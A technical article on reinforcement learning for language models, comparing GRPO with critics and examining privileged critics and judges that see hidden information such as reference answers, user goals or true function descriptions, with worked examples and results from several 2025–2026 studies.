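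DeepSeek-R1 used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which replaces the critic's prediction with an average. The model writes several responses to one prompt, and the average of their rewards becomes the baseline. If three of eight responses to a maths problem are right, the average is 0.375. Every token in a right response then gets an advantage of +0.625, and every token in a wrong one gets −0.375. (The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.)

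GRPO saves the memory and engineering work of a second large model and avoids the harm an inaccurate critic can do. But critics may not have been tested fairly. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that the DeepSeek-R1 comparison covered only two values of $\lambda$, 0.95 and 1. At 0.95, the final reward counts for less than 1% of its full weight at a token 90 places before the end, and reasoning responses run to thousands of tokens. Other methods that give each token its own credit need either a critic or extra responses, and *CreditFilter* (2026) notes that GRPO and its variants have largely displaced these methods.

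### Credit for each token

Suppose a model solving an equation has a 0.4 chance of success at the start, 0.7 after a useful substitution and 0.1 after a sign error. Its final answer is wrong, so the return is 0. GRPO discourages every token in the response equally. With an accurate critic and $\lambda = 1$, each token's advantage is the return minus the critic's prediction just before that token, so the substitution gets −0.4, the sign error −0.7 and everything afterwards −0.1.

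The substitution was a good step, but because this response fails, the substitution gets an advantage of −0.4 and training makes it less likely. Averaging over many responses corrects this. After the substitution, the model succeeds 70% of the time, and in those responses the substitution gets +0.6. Its average advantage is 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = +0.3, which equals the increase in the chance of success.

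GRPO also gives tokens the right credit on average. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) attributes this to upward pushes from right responses and downward pushes from wrong ones cancelling out. In its experiments, repeated GRPO updates on one batch kept widening the gap in value between boosted and suppressed tokens. A critic can still reduce noise, so that training needs fewer responses. It can also work with a single response per prompt, whereas GRPO has to wait for the slowest response in each group and learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal.

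Wei and colleagues tested this in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. In maths, the best version with a critic beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points when each update used 4 or 16 responses. With 1,024 or more, GRPO tied with or beat every version with a critic. For agents doing tasks in a computer terminal, versions with a critic led by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 responses per update, and all methods tied at 2,048. One run with a critic and 128 responses per update matched GRPO with 512 and used about a quarter of the computing time, 91 GPU-hours against 342. The terminal results come from one training run per setting.

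All the critics in that study saw information hidden from the model, such as the reference answer and a worked solution for maths, or the grading tests for terminal tasks. Ordinary critics often predict poorly, and *TPPO* (2026) reports that they fail to track how the chance of success changes during a response. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Privy to the Foil* that a critic has two hard jobs. It has to know what a correct solution looks like, which the model itself is still learning, and predict what the model will do next. A reference answer makes the first job much easier.

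### What a privileged critic may see

Venkatraman and colleagues, in work at the French company Mistral AI, call a critic with such extra input a **privileged value function**. For a response with a single reward $R$ at the end, it estimates

$$V(h, z) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid h, z],$$

where $z$ is the hidden information, and each token's advantage is $R - V(h, z)$. Extra information can't make the best possible prediction worse:

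$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - \mathbb{E}[R \mid h, z])^2\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[(R - \mathbb{E}[R \mid h])^2\big].$$

A trained critic may predict less accurately than is possible, though, and Venkatraman and colleagues warn that too much extra text could make its predictions worse.

Because of the baseline condition, the input must not reveal anything extra about the token that the model is choosing now.

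| Input to the critic | Allowed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer, proof sketch or corrected code | Yes | It existed before the response |
| Grading rubric | Yes | It existed before the response |
| Other responses to the prompt, with their rewards | Yes | The model wrote them independently |
| Later tokens of the same response | No | They depend on the current token |
| The response's own reward | No | It depends on the current token |
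| Later feedback on the response, such as a compiler error | No | It depends on the current token |

Giving the critic other responses lets the method work on tasks without a reference answer. GRPO already uses something close to a privileged critic. The average reward of the other responses in a group predicts a response's reward from information the agent doesn't see, and computing it requires no training.

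A response's own reward can also leak into the critic's prediction through its weights. If the critic is trained on a response before scoring it, the critic may have memorised the outcome. In the extreme case, it would predict every return exactly, all the advantages would be zero, and the language model would learn nothing. Venkatraman and colleagues therefore compute the advantages before training the critic.

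Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VASPO*, deliberately do the opposite. They update the critic on each new batch before using it to score that batch, so that its predictions fit the current model. This breaks the strict guarantee, but in their experiments, average accuracy on four maths benchmarks fell from 56.3% to 55.0% without the early update. A slightly biased critic may therefore work better than an unbiased one that lags behind the model.

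### Puzzles, code and Sudoku

Venkatraman and colleagues compared three baselines: the group average, an ordinary critic and a privileged critic. The agent was always Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The two critics had the same training settings and computing resources and differed only in their inputs.

| Task | Hidden input | Responses per prompt | Updates | Runs per method |
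|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym | Reference answer | 1 | 800 | 2 |
| Reasoning Gym | Reference answer | 8 | 800 | 2 |
| CodeIO | The three other responses and their rewards | 4 | 650 | 3 |
| Sudoku | The solved grid | 4 | 600 | 3 |

Reasoning Gym is a mixture of computer-generated reasoning problems. In CodeIO, the model reads a program and either predicts its output for a given input or finds an input that would produce a given output. In Sudoku, the model fills in one cell per turn, in conversations of up to 32,768 tokens.

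The privileged critic led to the highest training reward in all four settings. With one response per prompt in Reasoning Gym, the two critics did about equally well for much of training, and then the ordinary one levelled off. With eight responses, both critics beat the group average, and the privileged one had a small lead. In CodeIO, the ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group average. The privileged critic had no reference answer there, but it beat both by a growing margin.

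Venkatraman and colleagues also measured **explained variance**, the share of the variation in returns that the critic's predictions account for:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(R - \hat V)}{\operatorname{Var}(R)}.$$

An explained variance of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the critic does no better than a constant. The privileged critic had the higher explained variance in every setting. The gap was smallest in Reasoning Gym with eight responses, where the difference in reward was also smallest. It was largest in Sudoku, where the privileged critic raised the reward most.

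Their explanation for Sudoku is that a wrong digit often breaks no visible rule and becomes a problem only many turns later, when some other cell has no possible digit left. To judge a half-filled grid, an ordinary critic has to work out whether it can still be completed, which amounts to solving much of the puzzle. A critic with the solved grid only has to compare the two. Since a proper Sudoku has a single solution, the puzzle already determines the solved grid, and seeing it saves the critic the work of solving. This fits Baisero and Amato's idea of the state as a feature. The explanation remains a hypothesis, because Sudoku also had the longest conversations and no experiment separated the effect of length from that of hidden errors.

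Another experiment suggests that a poor critic does most of its damage early. It used a baseline called TETHER, which mixes the group average with an ordinary critic's prediction:

$$b = (1 - \rho) \times \text{group average} + \rho \times \text{critic's prediction}.$$

The weight $\rho$ starts at zero and follows whichever mixture best predicted recent returns. In Sudoku, the ordinary critic alone did worse than the group average, and the mixture recovered much but not all of the lost performance. Yet $\rho$ ended up higher there than in any other task, so the critic had evidently become useful by then. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that its bad early predictions had held the agent back, and that the agent never caught up. If they are right, a reference answer helps partly by making the critic useful sooner.

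The main experiments used $\lambda = 1$ to keep the gradient unbiased, but in Reasoning Gym, lowering $\lambda$ to 0.999888 clearly improved the results with both critics. Over 8,192 tokens, this small change reduces the weight of the final reward to 40%.

The study has several limits:

- **Scale.** All the models had about 4 billion parameters, and Venkatraman and colleagues did not test agents on longer tasks, where they expect larger gains.
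- **Computing cost.** They gave each method the same number of responses but not the same hardware. The critics needed two extra machines with eight GPUs each, which doubled the hardware for Reasoning Gym with eight responses.
- **Group size.** GRPO had only four or eight responses per prompt. They argue that more would help little, since going from 8 to 16 lowers the typical error of the average only from 0.19 to 0.13 at most, but they did not test this.
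- **Critic training.** The critics had only 20 updates of practice before the agent started to learn, and other work has found that longer preparation helps.

Their results are also rewards on the training tasks, so they show that the agent learned those tasks faster, but not that it became better at new problems.

### Faster learning and earlier overfitting

In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) did measure performance on new problems. They wanted a stable way to train with a critic and one response per prompt. As a first test, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve some of the time. Training should bring the reward close to 100%, so a failure would point to a fault in the method.

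Standard PPO failed the test, because its reward rose and then collapsed. Qi and colleagues fixed the problems one by one:

- **Limiting updates by probability.** PPO limits the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, which restricts rare tokens too much and common ones too little. The replacement limits the change in the probability itself.
- **Bounding the prediction.** An ordinary critic can predict a return of 3 when the maximum is 1. For rewards between 0 and 1, they computed the prediction as $\tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi \arctan(x)$, where $x$ is the critic's raw output, which keeps it in range.
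- **Training the critic on actual returns.** With a $\lambda$ of 0.99, the critic's training target contains its own earlier predictions. Explained variance measured against that target quickly approached 1 while the agent's training was still unstable. High explained variance is therefore meaningful only when it refers to actual returns.
- **Leaving the advantages unscaled.** Many programs rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size. Once the agent gets nearly everything right, this turns small random differences into large updates.
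- **Adapting $\lambda$ to length.** They set $\lambda = 1 - 1/(0.4L)$ for a response of $L$ tokens, so that the final reward has a similar weight in short and long responses.

Another experiment gave the critic the reference answer. On the 1,460 problems, the training reward rose faster and more steadily, and explained variance was higher. Accuracy on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which was not part of the training, also rose faster at first, but it peaked earlier and then began to fall. The agent was overfitting, as it kept improving on the training problems while getting worse on new ones.

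The agent never saw the answers, so it can't have copied them from the critic's input. A more likely cause is that it learned faster. Each run produced about 1.5 million responses, or roughly 1,000 per problem, so an agent that learned faster had more time left to memorise. Another experiment supports this explanation. A fixed $\lambda$ of 0.99 without any hidden information gave the fastest learning of the settings compared, and accuracy on the AIME again fell after an early peak. If speed is the cause, stopping earlier or using more problems should help.

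On a set of 40,300 problems, giving the critic the reference answer sped up training, raised explained variance and improved AIME accuracy. Official solutions also helped a little, although only about 7,300 of the problems had one. The larger experiment differed from the small one in other ways, including a period of critic training before the agent's first update, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the number of problems.

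Qi and colleagues then tested open-ended prompts, where another language model graded each response against a rubric written for that prompt. When the critic saw the rubric too, its explained variance rose, but the agent did no better than with an ordinary critic trained by the same method. With either critic, the agent learned faster than with GRPO, which eventually caught up. The researchers suggest the task may have been too easy for the rubric to make a difference.

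The paper acknowledges that its evidence covers only maths and rubric rewards, that the method needs a known range of rewards, and that comparisons with equal numbers of responses don't count the critic's computation. On two larger models, each with 30 billion parameters, the method matched GRPO on one and beat it on the other, using one response per prompt where GRPO used 16.

### Which hints help most

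Two later studies compared different kinds of hidden information. Liang and colleagues showed their critic other responses to the same problem, labelled right or wrong, with one of each where possible. Wu and colleagues gave their critic a worked solution with the answer. The table shows average accuracy on each study's test problems, in per cent.

| Study and agent | Hidden input | Ordinary critic | Privileged critic |
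|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Answer only | 43.5 | 45.6 |
| Liang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Labelled responses | 43.5 | 50.3 |
| Liang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Answer only | 47.9 | 48.5 |
| Liang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Labelled responses | 47.9 | 51.6 |
| Wu and colleagues, maths | Solution and answer | 53.5 | 55.7 |
| Wu and colleagues, logic puzzles | Solution and answer | 59.2 | 59.7 |

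The labelled responses helped much more than the answer. The contrast between right and wrong attempts seems essential, because most of the gain disappeared when Liang and colleagues removed the labels or showed two responses that were both right or both wrong. An answer lets the critic check a finished response, but the critic also needs to know how the model tends to go wrong, which a failed attempt by the same model shows.

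Liang and colleagues compared the critics' predictions with the model's success rate over 256 completions of each partial response. Near the end of a response, the squared error was about 0.15 for the ordinary critic and 0.05 for the privileged one. Given one partial response that went on to succeed and one that went on to fail, the privileged critic scored the successful one higher 94% of the time, compared with 78% for the ordinary critic.

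Good hints can also make up for a critic's smaller size. For the 4-billion-parameter agent, a privileged critic with 0.6 billion parameters had an explained variance of 0.66, compared with 0.45 for an ordinary critic as large as the agent. The agent reached 47.8% accuracy with the small critic, 4.3 points higher than with the ordinary one. This weakens the objection that critics need too much compute, although the labelled responses make the critic's input longer.

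Wu and colleagues found that giving the critic a worked solution improved its predictions near the end of a response but made them worse near the beginning. Early on, the model has written little that the critic could compare with the solution, and knowing the solution doesn't reveal whether the model will find it. The critic with the solution had lower overall error but was less well calibrated, meaning its predicted probabilities matched actual success rates less closely.

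### When a better prediction makes the gradient noisier

Venkatraman and colleagues expect hidden information to help because better predictions reduce the variance of the policy gradient. This is often true, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics. Write $s$ for the gradient term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)$. With a valid baseline $b$, the variance of one action's contribution is

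$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - b)^2\, \lVert s \rVert^2\big] - \big\lVert \mathbb{E}[R\, s] \big\rVert^2.$$

The baseline doesn't affect the last term. The first term is the squared prediction error weighted by $\lVert s \rVert^2$, which is large for actions the agent rarely takes. Training a critic to predict returns leaves out this weighting. Venkatraman and colleagues mention it in an appendix, and *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) equates lower prediction error with lower variance only as an approximation.

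The approximation can fail badly, as a small example shows. An agent chooses A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Its only parameter is the log-odds of choosing A, so $s$ is +0.1 for A and −0.9 for B. The user is equally likely to want A or B, the agent can't tell which, and the right choice earns a reward of 1. In the table, the prediction error is the average of $(R - b)^2$.

| Baseline | Prediction if the user wants A | Prediction if the user wants B | Prediction error | Gradient variance |
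|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, without the goal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0225 |
| Accurate, with the goal | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.0657 |
| Lowest variance, with the goal | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.0081 |

Giving the critic the goal cuts its prediction error by almost two thirds but nearly triples the gradient variance. The increase comes from the rare cases where the agent picks B. If the user wants A, the critic predicts 0.9 and the return is 0, so the contribution to the gradient is (−0.9) × (−0.9) = +0.81. Without the goal, it is (−0.5) × (−0.9) = +0.45. If the user wants B, the contribution is −0.81 with the goal and −0.45 without it. The positive and negative contributions cancel on average, because both actions have the same average return, but they are larger when the critic knows the goal.

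The baseline in the last row has the lowest variance and by far the worst predictions. It comes from a formula in *Beyond variance reduction* (2020), applied to each goal separately:

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\, \lVert s \rVert^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert s \rVert^2\big]}.$$

If the user wants A, only choosing A earns a reward, so $b^*$ = (0.9 × 0.01)/(0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81) = 0.1. With $b^*$ as the baseline, both actions contribute +0.09 when the user wants A and −0.09 when the user wants B, so the only remaining variance comes from the goal.

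The result is different when the hidden fact is the task's difficulty. Suppose the agent succeeds with probability 0.9 on easy tasks and 0.1 on hard ones, whichever action it takes. A critic that knows the difficulty again lowers the prediction error from 0.25 to 0.09, but the gradient variance falls in the same proportion, from 0.0225 to 0.0081. Because the reward doesn't depend on the action, the weights don't matter and $b^*$ equals the accurate prediction. Two critics can therefore have the same explained variance, here 0.64, and opposite effects on the gradient variance.

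Even within one task, giving the critic the user's goal can make one parameter easier to learn and another harder. For the assistant that can guess or ask, it lowered the variance for the parameter that controls asking from 0.031 to 0.026. If a second parameter controlled how the assistant divides its guesses between A and B, the goal would raise the variance for that parameter from 0.023 to 0.032. Lyu and colleagues showed that extra information adds noise when the critic's prediction replaces the return. Here the noise can increase even though the critic is only a baseline.

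Researchers have long known that the value function isn't the best baseline. *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (2022) calls it a heuristic "with seemingly little formal justification" and gives conditions under which it is optimal. Most training methods use it anyway because the weights $\lVert s \rVert^2$ usually take a lot of compute to calculate for a large network, as *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) explains. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) derives baselines for language models that give more weight to responses with a larger $\lVert s \rVert^2$.

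How much this matters for a language model probably depends on how much each token affects the outcome. In a long solution, most individual tokens barely change the chance of success. They resemble the example with easy and hard tasks, so a reference answer should reduce noise. Tokens that settle the outcome, such as those that commit an assistant to one reading of an ambiguous request, are closer to the example with the hidden goal.

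In the rubric experiment by Qi and colleagues, the rubric made the critic more accurate without helping the agent, which is consistent with a loose connection between prediction and learning. Wei and colleagues measured gradient noise directly, though only in simulated control tasks. In 66 of 90 comparisons on a simulated running robot, critics gave less noise, relative to the size of the average gradient, than GRPO's group averages did. Those critics also bootstrapped, which reduces noise by itself, so the result doesn't show how much the hidden information contributed. The language model studies mainly report explained variance, which doesn't show this either.

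## Judges that reward an assistant for serving a goal it cannot see

Unlike a critic, a judge sets the reward, so its mistakes change what the agent learns to do. A privileged judge knows the user's goal and scores messages from an assistant that doesn't. Two recent projects trained language models with such judges, and both report gains. One converts the judge's scores into rankings before training on them, which can remove the assistant's incentive to ask questions.

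### The best response to an unknown goal

Suppose that a simulator draws a goal $c$ at the start of each conversation and keeps it fixed. The assistant sees only the conversation $h_t$ and writes a message $a_t$. The judge sees the conversation, the message and the goal, and gives a score $r(h_t, a_t, c)$. Training maximises the average total score:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r(h_t, a_t, c)\Big].$$

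The policy $\pi(a \mid h)$ can't vary with $c$, so the assistant needs one rule for all the goals that fit the conversation so far. Let $Q(h, a, c)$ be the total score to expect after message $a$ if the goal is $c$ and the assistant then carries on as well as it can without seeing $c$. The best message is

$$a^*(h) = \arg\max_a\; \mathbb{E}_{c \mid h}\big[Q(h, a, c)\big].$$

Because the assistant can't see the goal, training averages the reward over possible goals before maximizing over responses. An assistant that could see the goal would maximize first, picking the best response for each goal, and in the ask-or-guess example it would deliver the right thing at once. A judge that knows the goal therefore trains the assistant to respond as well as it can under uncertainty, which in the example means asking a question, rather than to act as though it knew the goal too.

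All this assumes that a question gets credit for the better answer it leads to, but ordinary ratings often don't give it that credit. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, point out that annotators usually rank candidates for the next message by looking only at the conversation so far. They suspect that this favours complete answers that presume one reading of the request. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) reports a case of this. Its trained models were more likely to ask clarifying questions and got lower reward scores, which the paper attributes to questions being less immediately helpful.

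To credit the assistant's questions for their value, a judge can score only the end result and let the training procedure distribute the credit among the messages. It can instead score each message by its expected consequences, which is harder but gives a less noisy signal.

### Writing code for a user who has a program in mind

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) took the second route. The team, from Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, first built ColBench, a benchmark in which an assistant and a simulated user make something together.

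In the backend task, the assistant must write a Python function of up to 50 lines. It gets the function's name and inputs and a general description that leaves out many details, such as what to do in edge cases. The simulated user is a larger language model that can see the reference code. It answers questions briefly and doesn't write code. The assistant has at most ten rounds, and ten hidden unit tests then check its function. The reward is 1 if the function passes all ten and 0 otherwise.

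In the frontend task, the assistant designs a web page. It can show the user a draft in each round, and the user describes how the draft differs from a reference page. The reward, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the final page looks to the reference.

There are about 10,000 training tasks of each kind. Conversations with real people are expensive, so Zhou and colleagues trained on a fixed set of recorded conversations with the simulated user, 15,000 of them for the backend task. The simulated user talked with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had not yet been trained on these tasks. The assistant started from the same model.

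### Scoring each turn

SWEET-RL has two stages. The first trains a model to score single messages with the reference in view. The training data are pairs of conversations about the same task, one with a higher final reward ($+$) than the other ($-$). The model learns scores $A_\theta$ whose sum is higher for the better conversation, by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\sum_t \beta A_\theta(h_t^+, a_t^+, c) - \sum_t \beta A_\theta(h_t^-, a_t^-, c)\Big),$$

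where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn wins and losses into scores.

The name $A$ stands for advantage. If the user's replies are predictable, the advantages in a conversation add up to

$$\sum_t A(h_t, a_t, c) = \sum_t r(h_t, a_t, c) - V(h_1, c),$$

because the values in between cancel. Both conversations in a pair start from the same request and the same reference, so $V(h_1, c)$ cancels as well. (Zhou and colleagues leave that term out of their proof, which does no harm here.) Comparing sums of advantages is therefore the same as comparing total rewards.

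That is also a weakness, because the loss constrains only the sums. A model that gave 0 to every question and put the whole reward on the final answer would do just as well by this measure. How the credit spreads over the turns has to come from the form of the model, which is

$$A_\theta(h_t, a_t, c) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid h_t, a_t^{1:l-1}, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l \mid h_t, a_t^{1:l-1}, c)}.$$

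Here $a_t^l$ is the $l$-th of the message's $L$ tokens. Both $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are language models that read the reference code, but only $\pi_\theta$ changes in training. A message scores well if training has made its tokens more probable. The formula uses the language model's ordinary output, so the scoring model can use what it has already learned about code and conversation.

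The second stage trains the assistant and needs no further conversations. For each recorded point in a conversation:

1. The assistant, which sees only the conversation, writes 16 candidate messages.
2. The scoring model, which also sees the reference, ranks them.
3. The procedure picks one message at random from the top half ($a^+$) and one from the bottom half ($a^-$).
4. The assistant learns to prefer the first to the second.

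Step 4 uses direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains a language model on pairs without a separate reward:

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta' \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a^+ \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid h)} - \beta' \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a^- \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^- \mid h)}\Big).$$

Zhou and colleagues call the scoring model a critic. It starts out by predicting the reward, but the assistant then trains directly on its preferences, so it is a judge by the test of where its output enters the formulas. Venkatraman and colleagues make the same distinction between SWEET-RL and their own method, where the critic supplies only a baseline or advantage estimates.

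### What the reference added

The table shows results for the backend task on 1,000 new problems, in per cent.

| Assistant | Unit tests passed | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, has to answer at once | 11.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 34.2 | 22.4 |
| Fine-tuned on successful conversations | 40.9 | 28.2 |
| Multi-turn DPO (pairs of whole conversations) | 48.0 | 34.4 |
| SWEET-RL | 56.8 | 40.4 |
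| SWEET-RL, scoring model can't see the reference | 44.0 | 31.2 |
| SWEET-RL, scores from a new output layer | 45.3 | 36.2 |
| SWEET-RL, without dividing by message length | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o, no training on the task | 54.6 | 40.4 |

The small trained model matched the much larger GPT-4o. It beat multi-turn DPO by six points, with a standard error of about two points from the choice of test problems alone. On the frontend task, SWEET-RL's pages were closer to the reference than GPT-4o's 48.2% of the time, compared with 42.8% for multi-turn DPO's pages.

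Without the reference, the scoring model led to fewer solved problems than multi-turn DPO, which uses no turn-level scores. All the trained assistants had some help from hidden information, because the unit tests that sorted good conversations from bad ones also come from the reference. Using the reference to judge which messages deserved credit added 9.2 points, raising the share of problems solved from 31.2% to 40.4%.

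Seeing the reference doesn't by itself make a model a good judge, though. In another experiment, the untrained assistant wrote several candidates at each turn and a judge chose which one to send. An untrained Llama 3.1 8B that saw the reference helped only a little as the judge. Zhou and colleagues found that length and format easily swayed it, whether or not a message was useful. A model trained to predict the chance of success also did badly, in one case giving a confusingly worded message on the second turn a 97% chance of leading to a correct program. The trained scoring model chose best, which is the main evidence that it had learned to spread credit sensibly over the turns. The scoring model needs a fair amount of data, however, and with only 3,000 conversations SWEET-RL did worse than multi-turn DPO.

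In the published examples, the trained assistant asks more questions. One task calls for a function that decides whether a government should recognise a tribe, and the reference sets a 25% threshold for ancestry. The untrained assistant asks two rounds of questions, learns the threshold and then writes a wrong function. The trained one asks four rounds, but its simulated user keeps replying that it isn't sure of the threshold, and the final code omits it. Zhou and colleagues nonetheless present the trained assistant as one that answers only after collecting all the information.

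Asking questions also doesn't lower the reward in this task, which depends only on the tests, and the assistant's instructions tell it in capital letters to try to ask for clarification. The frontend instructions mention the efficiency of the conversation, but the reward there doesn't include it. ColBench can therefore show that an assistant has learned to get more out of a conversation, but it provides little evidence about whether the assistant knows when a question isn't worth the user's time. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a later benchmark with hidden user intents, reports costs alongside success because a high success rate over many turns may mean that the assistant asks too much.

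### Probing a function with hidden code

The hidden fact can also be what a piece of code does. In *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs*, Ashok, Thomason and May (2026) gave language models Python functions that the models could run but not read. The agent starts with two examples of inputs and outputs. It can then try inputs of its own, and has to describe in words what the function does. Their benchmark, PAU, has about 3,900 functions for training and 741 for testing.

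A language model scores each description from 1 to 5 against the true one. As a second measure, a coding model writes a function from the description. The code match is the share of test inputs on which this function gives the same output as the original. Even with the true descriptions, the code match is only 73%, so 100% isn't a realistic target.

The tested models mostly gave up too early. For example, one function removes every plus sign from a text. Claude-4-Opus tried a few ordinary words and a number, saw the words come back unchanged, and concluded that the function returns its input. It never tried a text with a plus sign. In the three strongest models, shallow exploration accounted for 48.7% of failures. Another 43.3% were reasoning errors, including descriptions that contradicted outputs the model had already seen.

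To train better explorers, Ashok and colleagues used a judge that knows the true description. It is a frozen copy of the model that the agent starts from, so the agent can't be learning from a more capable model. The agent works in rounds of three steps, and each step has its own reward:

- **Planning the next input.** The judge rates from 0 to 9 how well the planned input would test the current hypothesis, and the reward is the rating divided by 9.
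- **Writing the input.** The agent gets 0.025 if the function runs and −0.5 if the input is malformed or causes an error.
- **Revising the hypothesis.** The agent updates its description and decides whether to stop. The judge compares the description with the true one, which gives a rating $s$ between 0 and 1, and the reward is $2(s + b)$. The bonus $b$ is +1 for stopping with $s$ above 0.7 or continuing with $s$ below 0.3, −1 for stopping with $s$ at 0.7 or less, and 0 otherwise.

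There are also penalties for long outputs at every step and a penalty of 1 for reaching the limit of 40 steps. Working out the last reward for a few ratings shows what the schedule encourages:

| Judge's rating of the description (out of 9) | Reward for stopping | Reward for continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | +2.0 |
| 3 | −1.3 | +0.7 |
| 6 | −0.7 | +1.3 |
| 9 | +4.0 | +2.0 |

In every row, the better decision earns more. But in the right-hand column, a useless description earns as much as a perfect one and more than a half-right one. If the training procedure adds up the rewards of an episode, an agent could collect more by keeping a useless description through all 13 or so rounds than by stopping early with a perfect one. The trained agents didn't do this, since their descriptions improved. But they averaged 12.5 and 15.3 queries per function, so they may have learned to keep going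 more than to recognise when they were done.

Training raised the average description score by 0.13 and the average code match by 6.27 percentage points. A trained 8-billion-parameter model scored 2.591, about the same as GPT-5-mini at 2.595. The gains are modest on a five-point scale, but they seem to come from exploration, because the trained models did no better than before when they had to answer from the two starting examples alone.

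Ashok and colleagues also trained two models with parts of the method missing. The table gives the description scores.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.92 | 1.99 |
| Judge sees the true description | 2.04 | 2.13 |
| Same judge, reward only at the end | 1.86 | 1.91 |
| Same rewards, judge can't see the description | 1.22 | 1.34 |

Hiding the description from the judge did about five times as much harm as the full method did good. A likely reason is that a judge without the description can only rate how plausible a hypothesis sounds, and under this schedule an agent earns the full 4 points by stopping as soon as it has something plausible. (Fine-tuning on transcripts from a model that knew the function also made the agents worse.)

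A frozen judge that saw the answer worked here, but a similar one helped little in ColBench. The judges had different tasks. The largest rewards in PAU depend on comparing two descriptions of a function, which is fairly easy for a language model. In ColBench, the judge had to predict whether a question on the second turn would lead to a correct program several turns later. The two experiments also measured different things, since the ColBench judge only chose among messages and wasn't used for training.

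Ashok and colleagues write that they are the first to use the asymmetric actor-critic approach to train language models with reinforcement learning. SWEET-RL had already described its method as asymmetric actor-critic in March 2025, and their paper doesn't cite it. A narrower claim might hold, because their assistant acts and collects rewards during training, while SWEET-RL trains its assistant on preference pairs from recorded data.

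### When knowing the answer rewards luck

A judge that knows the answer can reward an agent for a lucky guess. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to keep the answer out of the reward. In one of its tasks, an agent looking for an object under one of four cups has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding it. Suppose a judge who knows where the object is scores the agent's stated belief by the share of it that is true. "Cup 2 or cup 4" gets ½, while "Cup 4" gets 1 if the object is there and 0 if it isn't.

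The guess therefore also gets ½ on average, so the agent gains nothing by admitting that it doesn't know. This problem comes more from the scoring rule than from the judge's knowledge. If the judge instead used the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to the true cup, the honest belief would score log ½, or about −0.69, every time. Certainty about cup 4 would score 0 half the time and minus infinity otherwise. A judge that knows the answer can reward honest uncertainty, as long as its scores favor that uncertainty when averaged over the possible answers.

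Averages can still take many episodes to become reliable. Sin and colleagues avoid this problem by having the simulator compute the exact belief that the evidence supports. A planner then uses this belief to work out which actions are worth taking, and the agent's reward is the log-probability of its action under that plan. With two cups left, lifting either one earns about 0, while naming a cup earns −7.4 even if the object is under it.

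Across three models and three sets of tasks, this raised accuracy by 17.1 percentage points on average. Training with a language model that judged the agent's stated beliefs against the truth raised it by 7.9 points. Rewarding only the final answer lowered accuracy slightly with one algorithm and by 5.1 points with another.

The comparison doesn't settle whether a judge should know the answer, because the language model judged only what the agent said it believed, while the new reward was based on what the agent did. That difference may matter more than whether the judge knows the answer. When Sin and colleagues used the exact belief to reward only the agent's statements, one model did no better than before on the training games and worse on the other two sets. Their method also needs a simulator that can list every possible answer and work out the probabilities, which is feasible for cups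 but not for everything a user might want from a program.

### Scores say ask, rankings don't

SWEET-RL's judge gives each message a number, but the assistant learns only which of two messages had the higher one. For a single known goal, little is lost. When the assistant has to serve several possible goals, the sizes of the differences matter. The ask-or-guess example shows how much:

| Message | Score if the user wants A | Score if the user wants B | Average score | Comparisons won |
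|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |
| Deliver A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Deliver B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |

Asking has the highest average score. When the user wants A, delivering A beats asking by 0.1, and when the user wants B, asking beats delivering A by 0.9. But if the judge records only wins and losses, these two results count the same. All three messages then tie, so training on the comparisons doesn't teach the assistant to prefer any of them.

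SWEET-RL's sampling rule doesn't break the tie. The 16 candidates rank in the order deliver A, ask, deliver B if the user wants A, and in the reverse order if the user wants B. The top and bottom halves therefore swap, so over both kinds of user, each message is preferred as often as it is rejected.

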